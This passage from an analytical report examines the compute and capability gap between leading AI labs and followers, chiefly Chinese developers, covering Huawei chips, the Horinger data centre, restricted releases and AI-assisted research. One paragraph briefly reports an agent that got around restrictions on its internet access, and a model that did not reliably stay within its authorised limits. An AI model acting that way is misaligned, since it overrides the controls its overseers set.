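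The main limit on Huawei's chip output is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Chinese factories make little of it, so Huawei has relied on foreign stock that Epoch AI expects it to use up in 2026. With only Chinese memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. If it smuggled in ten times as much memory as Chinese factories made that year, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

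Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, does about half as much arithmetic per second as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. By this measure it is slower than its predecessor, the 910C, which does 76% as much arithmetic as an H100. Many 910Cs reportedly contain processors made by TSMC in Taiwan. Huawei depends more on a Chinese factory for the 950, and probably made its processors smaller so that fewer would have defects.

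In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) examine the use of these chips at one site in Inner Mongolia. They counted and measured the cooling units in satellite photographs, calculated how much heat the units could remove, and used that to estimate how much power the buildings could supply to computers. They left out one group of buildings with too little cooling for AI chips. Three of the four remaining groups appeared to be operating, based on evidence such as blurred colours on the roof fans, which indicated that the fans were turning. They then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips had filled the buildings, allowing four months between sale and use.

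The Horinger data centre in China has an estimated 105,000 910C chips and 8,000 older ones, which together equal about 81,000 H100s (90% confidence interval, 36,000 to 141,000). That makes it one of the largest AI data centres in the country, although two others may match or slightly exceed it. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times as much compute, and would still have eight times as much if Horinger were at the top of its estimated range.

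The compute gap between the Horinger data centre and the world's largest will probably grow. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects 141,000 H100-equivalents at the site in early 2028, 1.7 times the August 2026 figure. The record for the world's largest data centre has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If that rate continued for another eighteen months, the record would grow almost sixfold, to nearly fifty times Horinger's compute. This comparison covers a single Chinese site, and an unconfirmed second phase could expand Horinger far beyond Epoch AI's projection.

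A single site is also weak evidence of the national total. By the end of March 2026, Huawei had sold 907,000 of its 910C chips, equivalent to about 690,000 H100s, or 40% of what OpenAI alone was using three months earlier. Chinese developers also have Nvidia chips, but they share all of this hardware with each other and with every other Chinese business that runs AI.

These limits still leave room for much larger training runs. DeepSeek plans a cluster of at least 160,000 Ascend 950 chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). That is equivalent to about 80,000 H100s. At 40% utilization, a 90-day training run on the whole cluster would use 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This is about 25 times the pre-training compute of V4 Pro and almost four times Epoch AI's speculative figure for GPT-5. At 20% utilization, the run would still use about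 13 times as much compute as V4 Pro's. The comparison with GPT-5 will matter less by the time the cluster exists, because OpenAI is expanding too.

Lower efficiency is likely with Chinese chips, because programmers find their software unstable and poorly documented. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years, and to accept the extra cost of domestic ones when they have no choice. The food-delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips, a claim Cunningham examines in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*. If the claim is true, Chinese hardware can already support training runs like those of the strongest open-weight developers.

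### Models that outsiders can't use

Release dates can understate a leader's lead. Suppose a leader finishes a model in January and releases it in May, and a follower finishes and releases an equally good one in July. The releases are two months apart, but the follower reached that level six months after the leader.

Leading AI labs limited access to several of their strongest models in 2026. In April, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. On 1 September, OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber risk in its safety rules, and it began to release the model two days later. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. On 30 September, Google announced Gemini 4 Argon with restricted initial access.

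In the Astra case, unlike with a delayed release, anyone can test the public model, but its refusals on hacking tasks would lower its score and make trailing developers look closer to OpenAI than they are. Only evaluators with special access, such as AISI, can measure this effect.

When a leading developer doesn't sell access to its best model, followers can't distil it by training their own models on its answers. Ho lists this among the reasons why distillation might stop helping followers keep up. The leader can still use that model to train smaller ones for the public, but some of its abilities are lost before followers can distil those smaller models. Blocking only one subject has a narrower effect. For example, GPT-6 Astra's refusals on hacking don't stop anyone from collecting its answers to mathematics problems.

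Leading labs pay for their data centres partly by selling access to their models, so withholding a model loses them revenue. A lab that withholds its best model also risks losing customers to a rival that releases its own. Long release delays are therefore less likely for general-purpose models than for specific dangerous abilities.

### Using models to build better ones

A leader can have its best model write code, run experiments and analyse results before any follower has one as good. If this speeds up the leader's research, its lead can grow even when its compute advantage stays the same. Suppose AI assistance lets a leader improve its methods threefold in a year, while a follower without it improves its own twofold. If the follower can't copy the leader's extra improvements, a tenfold advantage in effective compute becomes fifteenfold.

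The leading labs report rapid growth in their use of AI for research and development. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic said that Claude wrote over 80% of the code it added to its own software in May. In September it said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose what to research. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, spending on coding agents by OpenAI's researchers has been doubling roughly every month.

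None of these figures measures how much faster research is going. A model can write most of the code while people still spend their time deciding which experiments to run and waiting for chips. Rising spending shows that researchers find the agents useful, but not how useful. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude was leading, so the 26% figure needs outside confirmation.

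Outside tests give more modest results. On 17 November 2026, Epoch AI reported that six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, had attempted real tasks from its own work and that none had met the standard it expects of an employee. In a July study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Both tests were demanding, and an assistant that fails them can still save its user a lot of time.

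In April, Ho judged that the gains in research speed from AI assistance were perhaps noticeable but not game-changing, and he expected that to change within a few years. The frontier on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen at a steady rate since September 2024, which fits his judgement so far. AI assistance might still be helping by making up for ideas that are getting harder to find.

Developers behind the frontier can use AI assistants too. Arcee, an American company, can pay for Claude, and Chinese labs can use GLM or Kimi. But they don't have the newest model in the months before its release, or the compute to run thousands of copies of it. The lack of compute may matter more, because automated researchers need chips both to run and to do their experiments.

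### What could narrow the gap

The leading labs sometimes pause training or delay releases. OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In late September, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI said it would pause other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised limits. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks in the summer of 2026.

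A pause helps followers catch up only if every leader pauses. If OpenAI stops for a month and Anthropic doesn't, the frontier keeps moving. If all the leaders stopped for a month, a six-month lag would shrink to five months at most, and they would resume with the extra chips that had arrived during the pause. Delaying a release helps followers even less, because it shortens the lag that benchmarks measure but the leader still has the model. The effects were also brief, since Epoch AI was testing GPT-6.2 Astra by mid-November. Dario Amodei's September proposal that the whole industry coordinate its pace would make more difference if followers didn't have to slow down too.

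Some developers of open-weight models have attracted new investment. Reflection has raised more than $2 billion, and Mint reports that Nvidia has invested in Reflection, Poolside and Thinking Machines. Nvidia has an interest in having many buyers for its chips. But OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI received nearly two-thirds of the $255.5 billion that AI start-ups raised in the first quarter of 2026. Joe Floyd, an early investor in Arcee, says other investors repeatedly told him they didn't want Arcee to succeed because its success would hurt their stakes in Anthropic or OpenAI. Even the $12 billion or more that DeepSeek was reportedly close to raising in October would pay for less than four months of Anthropic's compute.

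Chinese chips could improve sooner than expected. Huawei has brought forward the first of its Ascend 960 chips by three quarters, to early 2027, according to *Huawei unveils Ascend 960 SuperPoD as AI computing demand grows* in the Chinese state-run *Global Times*. Huawei says the new series will roughly double the performance of the old one. Huawei also connects its chips in larger groups than Nvidia does, which partly makes up for their lower speed. However, every new chip still needs scarce memory, and Nvidia is improving its products too.

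A change in American export policy could add more to China's AI computing power than Huawei's production does. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that if the United States exported three million Nvidia H200 chips to China in 2026, China would gain more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so the shipment would equal about three million H100s, more than three times the computing power of Huawei's output for the year.

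The hardest development to predict is another method like reasoning training, which DeepSeek reproduced within four months. Ho mentions such breakthroughs as a reason not to rule out labs with little compute. A follower would benefit most in the first months, while everyone was still using the method at small scale. A method that needs little compute at first can need much more once developers compete to get the most out of it, as Reflection's four weeks of reinforcement learning illustrate.

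### Opposing forecasts

RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (May 2025) predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones by the end of 2025, while the United States kept its lead in total compute. The prediction about compute held up better than the one about models. In January 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 still scored slightly below GPT-5, which was almost six months old.

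By then, Chinese technology leaders were tempering their expectations, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026). Tang Jie, the chief executive of Z.ai, said that "the truth may be that the gap is actually widening". His view is somewhat more credible because he had little to gain commercially from saying so, though Chinese executives may want their government to help them get more chips.

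Ho's forecast in April 2026 was more cautious. He thought the gap between American and Chinese AI was unlikely to narrow much within two or three years because of export controls and the difficulty of expanding Chinese chip production. He was less sure about later years, when China might make better chips or its government might commit more resources to advanced AI. Epoch AI's newer study of Huawei's plans gives reason for pessimism about those later years too, since it finds that Huawei's chips will trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030.

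Lambert similarly forecasts that open-weight models will lag by six to nine months. Even Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, who expect the gap to close eventually, think it will widen for years first. Michael Stewart of Microsoft's venture fund told the Wall Street Journal, in an article that Mint republished, that an open model could become the default choice. That could happen even if the gap widened, since many customers choose a model that is cheap and good enough.

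The compute figures support the forecasts of a longer lag for developers trying to stay near the frontier. The lag would grow from six months to nine if the leaders' compute advantage roughly doubled once more. Anthropic is currently doubling its spending on compute every six months, and followers would have to match that rate to keep the lag from growing.
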